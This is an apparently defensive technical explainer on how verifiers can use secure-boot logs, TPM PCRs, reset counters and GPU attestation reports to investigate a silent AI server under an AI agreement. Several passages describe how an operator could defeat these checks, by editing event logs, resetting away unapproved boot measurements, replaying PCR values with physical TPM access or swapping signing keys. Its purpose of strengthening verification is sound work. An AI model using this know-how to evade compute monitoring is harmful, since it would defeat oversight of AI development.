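# Forensic evidence from secure boot logs, monotonic counters and clocks after AI chip resets

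## Attestation, resets and the questions a silent chip raises

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the heavy computation of training and running AI models. Recent accelerators and the servers that house them can produce attestations, which are signed reports about their own identity and software. An attestation lets an outside party check a machine it does not own and cannot see. Cloud customers already use attestations to check rented hardware, and researchers have proposed that one country could use them to check another's data centres. In either setting, a machine may stop reporting for a while and then start again.

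Take a server with eight accelerators that sends an attestation every hour to an outside verifier. After three o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon the reports stop. At nine on Friday morning they resume, and every one of them passes: the signatures are good and the firmware is the expected firmware. The operator, meaning the party that owns or runs the server, explains that an electrical fault cut power to the rack and that the repair took until Friday. The verifier is left with a silent interval of sixty-six hours, counted from the last accepted report before the silence to the first accepted one after it, and with some questions:

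- Was the machine powered? From outside, a dead power line and an unplugged network cable look the same.
- How often did it restart? The operator's account predicts one restart, perhaps a few if technicians were testing the repair. Twenty would need explaining.
- Which firmware did it run? The reports on either side of the gap cover Tuesday and Friday. Other firmware could have come and gone in between.
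- Are Friday's reports fresh, or did someone prepare them earlier?
- Did the accelerators compute anything while nobody was watching?

The verifier cares most about the last question, whether the chip was computing while it was silent. The records help answer it mainly by helping to answer the other questions. An accelerator can't compute without power, so good evidence of a power cut would rule out computing while the power was off. Evidence that the chip had power is less conclusive, because an idle machine draws power too.

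### How the machine produces its reports

Attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number of fixed length computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A device can hash its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), sign the hash, and send the signed hash over an untrusted network.

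Attestation requires a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and fixed code that holds the key and does the first hashing. Every later check depends on the root of trust being correct, so no signature can show that it is sound.

From there the machine starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Under secure boot, a stage runs only firmware that has an approved signature. Under measured boot, which can be used alongside secure boot, a stage records the hash of each component before running it but may not block any of them. For a verifier investigating the sixty-six hours of silence, secure boot narrows down what could have run, although the approved firmware may include an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot lists what did load, but only since the latest start-up, because each restart begins a new list.

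The accelerators plug into a host server, which is an ordinary computer. The host usually keeps its measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that also stores keys and counters and signs statements about them. The accelerator keeps its own measurements. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, an attestation report from one of these chips contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. Each record includes the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares the hashes with reference measurements, the expected values that the manufacturer publishes.

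A verifier of an AI server therefore reads evidence from at least two devices that start separately. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed report from the Intel host processor about the software in a protected virtual machine, and a second report from the GPU. Both reports cover software as it loaded at launch, not what the machine did afterwards.

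The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, with each request. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how GPUs in NVIDIA's Hopper generation include the nonce in their report and sign the whole report. The GPU therefore cannot have signed the report before the verifier chose the nonce, so an old recorded report cannot pass as a new one. The nonce does not show what happened while the chip was silent, because a fresh report may still describe only what loaded at the most recent start-up.

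The signing key has a similar limit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the GPU as deriving that key from a secret fused into the chip, mixed with measurements of particular firmware. Changing that firmware should change the key, which helps reveal the change. But if the same inputs always yield the same key, as the description suggests, restoring the original firmware also restores the original key. Matching keys on Tuesday and Friday would therefore not rule out different firmware on Wednesday.

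The period the measurements cover depends on when the server last started. If it never restarted, the measurements it signs on Friday date from before the silence and cover the whole gap, at least for what it loaded at start-up. If it restarted at 8:50 on Friday, they cover only the last ten minutes.

### Kinds of restart

"Restart" has several meanings, and each reaches a different part of the machine. The table gives the usual pattern, though platforms vary.

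| Kind of restart | What starts afresh | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Cold power cycle: main power goes off and returns | Host processors, host firmware, operating system, accelerators | Parts that run on standby power, unless the supplies lose mains power too |
| Warm reboot: power stays on | Host processors, host firmware, operating system, and often the accelerators | The management controller and other parts on standby power |
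| Suspend and resume: memory stays powered while the processors sleep | Some host firmware runs on the way back | The operating system and the contents of host memory |
| Reset of the accelerator alone | The accelerator's own firmware, registers and memory | The host, its operating system and its TPM |

The standby row matters because a chassis power cycle does not activate new firmware in every component. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, a guide to the company's DGX H100 and H200 servers, lists the restart each component needs before new firmware takes effect. These servers have a motherboard tray, with the host processors and a management controller for remote administration, and a separate tray for the GPUs and the switches that connect them. Resetting the management controller activates new firmware in that controller only. A chassis power cycle, which an administrator can order remotely,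 activates new firmware for the host's start-up, the switches that link host and accelerators, and the GPU tray. To activate new firmware in the external root-of-trust chips and certain programmable logic chips, someone has to disconnect all the power supplies from the mains and reconnect them.

The root-of-trust chips therefore seem to keep running through an ordinary power cycle. If so, they can help test the operator's account of an electrical fault, because a loss of mains power should have restarted everything in the rack, including those chips. If a server's host restarted but its root-of-trust chips did not, that would fit a remote command better than a loss of mains power.

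An accelerator can restart with little sign of it on the host. NVIDIA's manual for its GPU administration tool, as quoted in *what does the command nvidia smi gpu reset do*, describes GPU reset as a way to clear the chip's hardware and software state when the whole machine would otherwise need a reboot. Administrators typically use it after a serious memory error, and since the Ampere generation they have been able to reset linked GPUs one at a time. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that resetting one AMD GPU may interrupt others directly linked to it, and that the exact reset sequence depends on the GPU generation, reset method, platform firmware and driver version.

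Eight accelerators in one server can have eight different histories without any tampering. An unbroken record from the host's TPM is evidence about the host, but it cannot rule out that an accelerator restarted, perhaps with other firmware, while the host stayed up.

### The operator holds the hardware

None of this would be very hard if the operator were at worst careless. The evidence is worth studying because the operator may be the party under suspicion, while also housing the machine and controlling its power, network and updates. In that case, a maintenance log that the operator's staff can edit is no more reliable than the operator's word. The useful records are those the operator cannot rewrite or forge without leaving a trace, and how many meet that standard depends on the chip.

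Manufacturers built commercial attestation for a milder version of this problem. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protected virtual machines of AMD's server processors, describes a customer who runs a program on someone else's hardware. Without attestation, the host could run the program unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code first, or run a different program altogether, and the customer could not tell. The customer distrusts the host but trusts the chip's manufacturer, whose keys underlie every signature.

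Between rival states, that second trust may also be missing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for the case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work together against the verifier. They doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips would hold up, though they allow that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM in 2020 despite its security certification, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. That count is awkward evidence, since it rises when people look harder and gives little indication of how many flaws remain open. The difficulty of repair is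 a stronger point, because manufacturers can patch firmware but usually not silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a more recent review of twenty mechanisms, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that companies sell today and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

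### Silent chips under an AI agreement

A cloud customer whose server goes quiet can move the work elsewhere, but for a party to an agreement that limits AI training, the silence leaves computing power unaccounted for. Some proposals also require proof that chips are inactive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires operators to power off chips when the available checks cannot show that their use is permitted. It also requires continual verification, by inspectors or other approved means, that the chips stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) adopt the same rule in the regime they judge technically sufficient for known facilities. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. Under such a rule, an operator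 cannot excuse a missing report by saying that the chip was switched off, because that is the claim of compliance that has to be proved.

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside the chip to network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. The one essential feature of the on-chip layer is a secure boot that is "at least tamper-evident", by which they mean impractical to disable or undermine discreetly. Tampering can be physical or digital, and it includes switching secure boot off where the hardware offers that option. Unless the chip is also tamper-proof, someone has to carry out random inspections to look for evidence of tampering. They also want the secure boot to include a private key that the operator cannot read or overwrite without leaving a trace.

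Ansari argues for the same standard and compares it to the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The standard is sensible because a verifier can accept hardware that a determined operator is able to open, as long as the opening can be detected afterwards. After a chip has been silent, though, someone has to inspect the machine itself or check a record that survived the gap.

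Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough ratings of each mechanism's technological readiness and estimate how long each would take to design and implement. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is needed that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
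|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Verification of chip identity | High | 1–3 years |
| On-chip cryptographic capabilities, such as secure signing | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-proof chips, which tampering destroys | Medium | 1–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates quickly and say they have low confidence in most of them. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions very optimistic. The "High" for tamper-evident chips covers video surveillance and seals on the packaging as well as, potentially, remote attestation, so it doesn't mean that a chip alone will show what happened to it. Many AI chips can already sign data, but the "Medium" for on-chip cryptography reflects doubt about whether they can do so securely against a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart think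 new chips could be needed.

Baker and colleagues also address the silent interval more or less directly. They note that on-chip verification requires certain firmware to be present continuously, which occasional checks do not establish. They suggest a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. They also suggest querying the chip at random moments and requiring a quick answer, although this may be impossible where security rules keep the machine off outside networks. Electricity meters could supply evidence from outside the chip.

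One proposed way to show continuous power is for the verifier to give the machine a password at start-up. The system software holds it in memory and returns it later. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, so a returned password suggests that the power stayed on. This inference depends on trusting the software that held the password, because a copy saved to disk would survive a power cut. Failure to return it is even weaker evidence, because the memory may have lost power for ten seconds or for the full sixty-six hours.

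## Measured-boot records and the last start-up

After a restart, a host server can usually supply an itemised record of what it loaded during start-up. This record is the most detailed evidence available from the host about its software, but it covers only one start-up. A verifier has to know how the machine makes the record and which parts the operator could change in order to judge it.

### From the first code to the signed quote

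A measured boot begins with the root of trust, whose code hashes the next piece of firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and then starts that firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, which does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because each stage measures the next before starting it, a malicious component cannot suppress its own measurement.

The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can only extend a PCR, not set it to a value of its choice. To extend a PCR, the TPM appends the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the combination and stores the result in the register.

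PCR(new) = H(PCR(old) || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the values are joined end to end. A PCR normally resets to zero each time the machine starts. After dozens of extensions it is still one number of the same length, and its value depends on every measurement and their order.

Nobody can recover the list of components from that number, so the host also records each measurement in an event log. Each entry gives the register, the type of event, the hash and some descriptive data, but not the time of day. The TPM has too little memory to hold the log, so it stays on the host, where an operator can use privileged software to edit it. The hashes in the edited log must still reproduce the values in the PCRs.

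A typical TPM has 24 PCRs. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the guide to an open-source code base for PC and server firmware, assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the platform firmware and 8 to 15 to the operating system. PCR 0 covers the manufacturer's own firmware, PCR 4 the boot loader, and PCR 7 the secure-boot settings, including the lists of accepted and forbidden signatures. This division helps to locate a change. If PCR 7 differs after a silence but PCRs 0 and 4 do not, someone has probably changed the secure-boot settings but not the firmware.

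When a verifier asks for evidence, the TPM signs the chosen PCR values together with the verifier's nonce. The signed statement is a quote. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, a study of measured boot on Linux and Windows, divide the verifier's work into three checks:

1. The signature on the quote is valid, and its certificate leads back to a trusted manufacturer.
2. The hashes in the event log belong to known components.
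3. Replaying the log, which means repeating every extension from the starting value, gives the PCR values in the quote.

### A boot with three events

A real SHA-256 value has 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a toy formula that is easier to follow. The formula multiplies the register's old value by 37, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The machine measures its firmware, boot loader and kernel into one register, which starts at 000. In the right-hand columns, somebody has replaced the boot loader.

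| Event | Expected measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with changed loader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 255 | 499 | 718 | 962 |
| Kernel | 863 | 326 | 863 | 457 |

The kernel is the same in both boots and has the same measurement, 863. The final values still differ because the register held a different number in each boot before the kernel was measured. The final value also depends on the order of measurement, so with the original components, measuring the kernel before the boot loader would give 214.

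Suppose the operator used the changed loader and then edited the log to show the expected measurement, 255. Replaying that log gives 326, but the TPM has signed 457, so the log must be false. If the operator leaves the log alone, replay gives 457, which matches the quote, and the verifier can detect the changed loader only by checking the log's entries and finding that 718 is not the reference measurement of any approved boot loader. Checking the entries is not enough without replay, because every entry in an edited log could match an approved measurement.

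The toy formula makes it easy to find a measurement that leads to a chosen result, which a real hash function must prevent. For example, a fourth measurement of 417 would bring the register from 457 back to 326. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement for SHA-256.

### What a match proves

If all three checks pass and nobody has extracted the TPM's private key, the verifier knows that a genuine TPM has received the listed measurements, in the listed order within each register, since its PCRs last returned to their starting values. Each hash also matches the published hash of an approved component.

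Concluding that the host ran those components and nothing else also requires assuming that the root of trust measured accurately and that every later stage measured everything it started. Code that no stage measures adds no entry to the log and does not change the PCRs, so replay succeeds whether or not that code ran.

The record is made at launch, so a match also doesn't cover what the host did afterwards. Linux can add to the coverage with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures files as the system uses them and extends PCR 10 with the results. How much this adds depends on which files the administrator has configured it to measure.

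The PCRs do not protect every part of the log. Swapping two neighbouring entries that belong to different registers changes neither register, so replay cannot confirm their order. TianoCore also describes "no action" entries, which give the reader of the log extra information but which the firmware does not have to measure, so replay does not test them. A verifier should therefore identify components by their hashes and treat the accompanying descriptions as hints.

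Besides component names, the log can hold other useful details about the last start-up. TianoCore calls for an entry when the firmware offers a debugger mode, and another when the platform has switched off its protection against devices that read memory directly. The firmware records each attempt to start an operating system, and adds another entry if the attempt fails and control returns to the firmware. It also adds a special marker if the machine started in an error state. Opening the set-up menu should also create an entry, unless leaving the menu always forces a restart.

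Suppose Friday's log shows one failed attempt to start an operating system and then a successful one. That would fit equally well with a machine recovering from an electrical fault or one whose disks somebody had swapped. The hash of the boot loader may help distinguish the two.

### Why the log cannot show earlier starts

The designers of measured boot deliberately excluded changing information from the PCRs. TianoCore lists the system clock, the number of boots, the reason for the last reset and the state of the battery among the things firmware must not measure. Serial numbers are also excluded. The aim is for a given configuration to produce the same values every time, so that people can know the correct values in advance.

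The rule removes information that an investigator would want. The firmware passes the operating system a standard table describing the hardware, which can include a reset count and the type of event that woke the machine. TianoCore's sample code sets such changeable fields to zero before it hashes the table, so the PCR values don't reflect them even when the machine has the information.

Identical PCR values on Tuesday and Friday are therefore consistent with a host that never stopped, one that restarted once, as the operator says, or one that restarted twenty times and ran unapproved software in between. An accurate log of the latest start-up would look the same in each case. To tell these histories apart, a verifier needs information from outside the PCRs, such as resetCount, the TPM's count of restarts, which the same quote contains.

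Different PCR values are more informative than matching ones. The firmware and boot loader normally finish their measurements before the operating system takes over, so a new value in PCR 0 or PCR 4 is good evidence that the machine restarted with something changed. A new value in PCR 10 is much weaker evidence, because IMA keeps extending that register while the machine runs.

An archive of earlier logs would help, but the usual Linux locations do not reliably provide one. Lacko and Švenda found measurements in three places. The main event log holds those made by the firmware and the early boot software. IMA keeps its own list, which the kernel presents as a virtual file. The third set comes from systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems. Since version 255, systemd has written its measurements to a file under /run. Earlier versions wrote them only to the system journal.

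A virtual file lasts only as long as the running kernel, and Linux systems normally keep /run in memory, so a restart clears both. The journal can survive on disk if the administrator has configured it to, but it is then a file the operator controls, like a maintenance log.

A saved log also needs a quote from the same start-up. Friday's PCR values cannot confirm a log from Wednesday, because the restart in between cleared the registers. Without a quote that the TPM signed on Wednesday, the verifier cannot rule out that the operator fabricated the log later. The verifier should therefore keep each log and quote as they arrive. This gives it a good record of every start-up it saw, but no record of the period when it received nothing.

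### Testing the log against an independent trace

Replay checks the host's log against PCR values that depend on measurements from the same host. Lacko and Švenda wanted evidence that did not depend on the machine under examination. They point out that earlier attacks had produced logs and PCR values that matched but misdescribed the boot. The log format was also designed for early start-up, when memory and storage are not yet ready, which limits how much can be learned from an entry.

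There are several ways to get an outside view of a computer's start-up. Mathematical proofs about the code work well for single components, but nobody has completed one for the full start-up of an ordinary PC. Probes on the circuit board need physical access and do not scale. Tracing tools inside the operating system miss everything that happens before the kernel loads, and malware with high privileges could interfere with them.

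The whole system runs as a virtual machine with a software TPM. TPMSpy sits on the channel between them and copies every command and response as it passes them along. The guest system needs no changes. Afterwards, scripts collect the guest's event log and compare it with the copied commands, which exposes any entry the guest dropped, added, reordered or altered.

Lacko and Švenda applied the tool to systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, and recorded 1,000 boots of each on the Linux distribution NixOS. They also examined Windows 11 and recent releases of Ubuntu and Fedora. The traces agreed with the event logs, which is reassuring for ordinary systems that have not been tampered with. The exceptions were the measurements by IMA and by systemd's later tools, which reached the TPM but appeared only in their separate files.

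A verifier who collects only the main log will therefore find PCR values that the log does not account for. In the Friday example, a mismatch in PCR 10, 11 or 15 might mean only that the operator's software sent one of the three logs. The verifier should ask for the missing logs before treating the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

The documentation was less reliable than the logs. A systemd component began measuring the kernel's start-up options into PCR 8 in a release that followed a February 2016 code change, but the project did not document this until version 248 in 2021. In version 251, the component switched to PCR 12. Lacko and Švenda did not find measurements of the start-up options or the file systems on Fedora 43, although the configuration should have produced them. The disk-encryption key measurement appeared only after they explicitly enabled it. Windows 11 showed a distinct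 pattern in PCRs 11 to 14, but Microsoft does not publish enough detail to check it.

These results are a reason to record a baseline before any silence occurs. The verifier, or someone it trusts, can start the same software versions in a laboratory and note which registers change and which files account for the changes. Without a baseline, an update from version 250 to 251 during an outage could look like an unexplained change in two registers.

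TPMSpy cannot establish what a suspect server did. Its record is reliable only if the virtual machine's host and the software TPM are trustworthy, and an operator running the server on its own premises controls both. Like replay, TPMSpy also misses any component that the guest never measures, because there is no command for the tool to copy.

### When the PCR values do not come from the boot

Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) showed in *Not Discrete Enough* that physical access to a TPM on a separate chip can let someone reproduce PCR values without the boot those values describe. This is a serious problem for evidence because all three of the verifier's checks still pass: the TPM's signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the log replay succeeds.

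If the operator has free access to the server, matching PCRs on such a machine prove only what values the TPM held. Inferring what the host ran requires further evidence, such as intact seals on the case or an inspection of the circuit board.

Werling and colleagues argue that TPMs built into the main processor are safer because they leave less for an attacker to reach. This is a reason to find out which kind of TPM a server has before relying on its quotes. Built-in TPMs still can't be assumed safe against a state, since Lacko and Švenda note that researchers have attacked them too.

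### The accelerator's own report

The host's PCRs may contain very little about the accelerators. TianoCore recommends that host firmware request measurements from capable devices during start-up and extend PCR 2 with the firmware hashes, and it points to a prototype. A host that does this has a second record of each accelerator's firmware, but only as of the host's own start-up. If an accelerator later restarts alone with different firmware, PCR 2 does not change.

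The verifier needs a report from the accelerator to determine its present state. NVIDIA's GPUs send this report as a response in the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that devices use to identify themselves and report measurements.

According to NVIDIA's documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport*, the driver's management library returns the GPU's report, the nonce, and a flag for an optional second report labelled CEC. The label matches the external root-of-trust chip in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, so the second report probably comes from that chip. The verifier's software then turns the evidence into a list of claims, each a single finding such as a version number or the result of a check.

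| Evidence | What it gives the verifier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce (32 bytes) | The GPU signed the report after the verifier's request | Everything before the request |
| Model, device identifier and certificates | Which GPU signed, and whether NVIDIA's certificates support its identity | Who has had the GPU, and where |
| VBIOS version and measurements | The firmware from the card's flash memory | Versions that came and went during the silence |
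| Driver version and measurements of driver-loaded firmware | The firmware that the host's driver copied onto the GPU | The driver itself |
| Fuse measurements | Permanent settings in the hardware | When, and why, a setting changed |
| Secure-boot status | Whether secure boot is on | Whether it was on earlier |
| Debug status | Whether debugging facilities are on | Whether anyone used them earlier |

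The VBIOS is the basic firmware stored on the graphics card. Fuses are tiny links in the chip that the manufacturer can set once and never restore. Some memory repairs set a fuse during the chip's life, and NVIDIA warns that such a repair can make attestation fail under older drivers.

The word "driver" in this evidence is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of the kernel driver, the host program that controls the GPU. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

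This gap matters after a silence because the kernel driver passes work to the GPU. A GPU with perfect measurements could have run instructions from altered host software without any difference in its report. Evidence about the driver has to come from the host. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* treats the driver and the GPU device as separate objects of attestation. Intel states in the documentation for its attestation service that trust in the GPU's protected environment relies on the processor's protected environment, so checking both is more secure than checking the GPU alone.

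Other parts of a large system also sign their own measurements. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch trays that link GPUs in the company's GB200 racks. Five root-of-trust chips on each tray sign firmware measurements, with one chip each for the management controller, the host processor and a programmable logic chip, and two for the switches. A TPM separately signs measurements of the boot loaders and some firmware settings.

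A nonce is optional in some requests to these chips. If the requester omits it, the tray's management controller generates one. Measurements collected this way don't prove freshness to an outside verifier, so the verifier should choose the nonce itself and check that the response contains it.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the verifier's software reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report and then fetches the reference measurements for those versions. A pass therefore shows that the firmware matches its published version, but not that this is the version the verifier expected. Tuesday's report and Friday's could both pass with different firmware. The verifier should compare the version numbers and individual hashes, and should keep the original signed reports, because a summary of passes and failures omits most of that detail.

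None of the documented fields counts resets or gives the GPU's time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists six overall claims and 31 detailed ones in version 3.0. Thirteen of the detailed claims concern the files of reference measurements, and others cover certificates, identity, the nonce, versions and the two status settings. The only dates are the expiry dates of certificates, which don't show when the GPU started.

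The measurements that the software compares with published values could not include a reset count either, because the hash would change at every reset and the comparison would fail. The report might conceivably carry a count in some undocumented form, but a verifier would not know how to read it. Based on what is documented, a GPU that restarted fifty times between Tuesday and Friday can produce the same findings, apart from the nonce, as one that never restarted.

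A device report can include some history from earlier in the current run. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers the company's network adapters, describes a signed status field that shows whether anyone has applied a debugging permit since the last reset, even if the permit is no longer in use. A reset clears this record, so after a restart on Friday, the field would not show that a permit was applied on Wednesday.

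## Reset and restart counters

Every quote also contains two counters, resetCount and restartCount, which the TPM stores in memory that survives power loss. By comparing Tuesday's counters with Friday's, the verifier can work out how many times the TPM reset during the silence. This lets the verifier check the operator's claim that the server restarted once, which it can't do from the PCR values.

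### What raises each counter

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defines both counters in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification that TPM manufacturers build to. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a version from March 2026 as the latest, but a server bought some years ago will have a TPM built to an earlier one.

resetCount goes up by one at each TPM Reset, which is a start-up at which the TPM has lost all its temporary state. Switching the machine on from cold causes a TPM Reset. So does an ordinary reboot, because the host normally resets its TPM when it resets itself. A higher resetCount is therefore no proof that the power failed.

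restartCount covers interruptions that leave at least some of the TPM's temporary state intact. The two counters behave as follows:

| Event | Usual cause | resetCount | restartCount | PCRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM Reset | Power-on or ordinary reboot | Up by 1 | Back to 0 | Start afresh |
| TPM Restart | Return from hibernation, in which the host saves its memory to disk and switches off | No change | Up by 1 | Start afresh |
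| TPM Resume | Waking from sleep | No change | Up by 1 | Keep their values |
| Dynamic launch | Software starts a newly measured environment without a reboot | No change | Up by 1 | Only the registers reserved for such launches start afresh |
| TPM2_Clear | Someone wipes the TPM, for example for a new owner | Back to 0 | Back to 0 | Keep their values |

If neither counter has changed by Friday, and nobody has cleared or tampered with the TPM, it has not started again since Tuesday. That would contradict the operator's account of an electrical fault, because a TPM that lost power would have to start again. Friday's measurements would then cover the whole silent period. The verifier has to check both counters because a host returning from hibernation has fresh PCRs but an unchanged resetCount.

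Both counters are 32 bits long, so each has about 4.3 billion possible values. An operator who rebooted the machine once a second would need 136 years to return resetCount to its old value.

restartCount is easier to lose. The Trusted Computing Group explains that returning it to zero at a TPM Reset loses no information about dynamic launches, because the change in resetCount already implies that those measurements started afresh. For a verifier who is counting restarts, the zeroing does lose information. Suppose that the host hibernates four times on Wednesday and reboots on Friday. Friday's quote shows resetCount up by one and restartCount at zero, with no sign of the four hibernations. The rise in resetCount is thus an exact count of TPM Resets but only a minimum for the number of times the host started. Servers rarely hibernate, so a restartCount above zero in an earlier quote is worth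 asking about.

The verifier should take the counters only from signed statements, such as a quote or the TPM's signed time report. Administrators can request the time report with the command described in *tpm2_gettime(1)*, part of the tpm2-tools set of command-line tools for TPMs. The command in *tpm2_readclock(1)* prints the same numbers without a signature, so its output is only as reliable as the operator who supplies it. *tpm2_gettime(1)* describes restartCount as a count of shutdown commands and dynamic launches, but in the specification, restartCount goes up at the start-up that follows a shutdown. The two definitions can give different totals because software may send several shutdown commands before the power goes off.

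### The episode that resetCount exposes

The specification illustrates the need for resetCount with a sequence of five steps:

1. The machine attests to trusted values.
2. It moves into an untrusted state.
3. It performs a transaction.
4. A TPM Reset takes place.
5. The machine attests to trusted values again.

In the example of the silent server, step 1 is the report at three o'clock on Tuesday. In step 2, the host loads unapproved software and measures it into a PCR. The transaction could be a training run. Nobody can remove the measurement from the PCR, so any genuine quote from this run would now reveal the software. The reset in step 4 returns the PCRs to their starting values, the host loads only approved software, and Friday's report passes. The episode would stay hidden without resetCount, which is higher in the second report than in the first.

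Once a machine's PCRs have changed, it can't get them back to the trusted values without a fresh start, which the counters record. So if the PCRs match and neither counter has moved, the host did not load any unapproved component that it would have measured.

### Counting when the values are disguised

A verifier may find a resetCount of about three billion in a quote. This is normal, because the TPM disguises some of the counter and clock values before signing them. Otherwise, the combination of values could be distinctive enough to identify a particular computer, and could let someone link two signing keys that the owner wanted to keep separate.

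The signing key determines whether a TPM reports its true reset and restart counts. A TPM groups its keys into hierarchies, each derived from its own secret seed. The platform hierarchy serves the machine's firmware, the endorsement hierarchy supports the identity that the manufacturer certifies, and the owner hierarchy serves the machine's owner. When the TPM signs with a key in the platform or endorsement hierarchy, it reports the true counts. For any other key, it first adds a separate offset to each of resetCount, restartCount and its firmware version number. It derives these offsets from an internal secret and the key's identity, and they stay the same for as long as the key exists.

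reported count = (true count + offset) mod 2^32

The "mod 2^32" means that the count runs up to 4,294,967,295 and then continues from zero, like a car's odometer. Subtracting one report from another removes the offset:

(reported after − reported before) mod 2^32 = true after − true before

The table shows a true count that goes from 41 to 44, as two keys with different offsets would report it.

| | Before | After | Difference |
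|---|---|---|---|
| True resetCount | 41 | 44 | 3 |
| Offset of 3,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,041 | 3,000,000,044 | 3 |
| Offset of 4,294,967,253 | 4,294,967,294 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the count seems to drop from over four billion to 1. The subtraction gives −4,294,967,293, and adding 2^32 gives 3. A verifier whose software omits the addition could mistake an ordinary reboot for a wiped TPM.

The offset cancels only if the same key signed both quotes. If the operator introduces a new key during the silence, the new offset is unknown and the subtraction gives a meaningless number. To keep the count going across a planned key change, the verifier can ask for a quote from the old key, then the new key, then the old key again, before the operator retires the old key. If the two old-key quotes have the same counters, no reset took place between them, and the verifier can calculate the difference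 between the two keys' offsets.

The verifier can also learn which reported restartCount value represents zero by requesting a quote straight after an ordinary reboot, before the host has slept, hibernated or made a dynamic launch. The same value will represent zero in later quotes signed with the same key.

### Three resets where the operator declared one

Suppose the true resetCount is 41 on Tuesday and 44 on Friday, and the operator has declared one reboot. The TPM has reset three times, so two resets are unexplained. Each value of resetCount labels one run of the machine:

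| resetCount | What the verifier knows about the run |
|---|---|
| 41 | Hourly reports until three o'clock on Tuesday, then nothing |
| 42 | It began and ended during the silence |
| 43 | It began and ended during the silence |
| 44 | It began during the silence. Friday's quote and log describe its start-up |

The extra resets show that the TPM had power and started up at least two times that the operator left out. But the counter doesn't record times, so run 42 could have lasted twenty seconds or twenty hours. It also doesn't record what software ran in either run or whether the accelerators did any work.

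Two extra resets do not prove that the operator lied. A technician who describes a whole afternoon's repair as "one reboot" would produce the same record. But the verifier can now ask the operator for an explanation, which must account for both extra resets and for the software that ran after each of them.

The operator may be able to supply some of the missing evidence. The Trusted Computing Group lists labelling event logs as one use of these counters, so that nobody can delete the log of a particular reboot without leaving a trace. A host could save its event log and a quote to disk at every start-up, even when the network is down. If nobody has cleared the TPM, a quote with a resetCount of 42 must come from run 42, even without a nonce from the verifier, because the TPM can sign that number only during that run.

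Such an archive would fill much of the gap that measured boot leaves. The signed quotes would stop the operator from fabricating the logs afterwards. The operator could still delete the files, but if the host normally saves a quote at every start-up, the operator would also have to explain why run 43 has none.

### One reset where the operator declared one

A resetCount that goes from 41 to 42 is consistent with the operator's account. It rules out any history with more than one TPM Reset, but many other histories remain possible. The specification's five steps contain only one reset, so an operator who ran unapproved software after Tuesday's last report and then rebooted would have the same record.

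The server could also have run approved software throughout. Perhaps the electrical fault was real, and the technicians restored power and restarted the server at 5:10 pm on Tuesday but left the network cable unplugged. The server could then have computed for almost 64 hours before anyone reconnected it. On Friday the count would be right, the PCR values would match and the quote would be fresh. To distinguish this from a three-day power cut, the verifier needs evidence of how long the machine had power, which the TPM Clock may provide.

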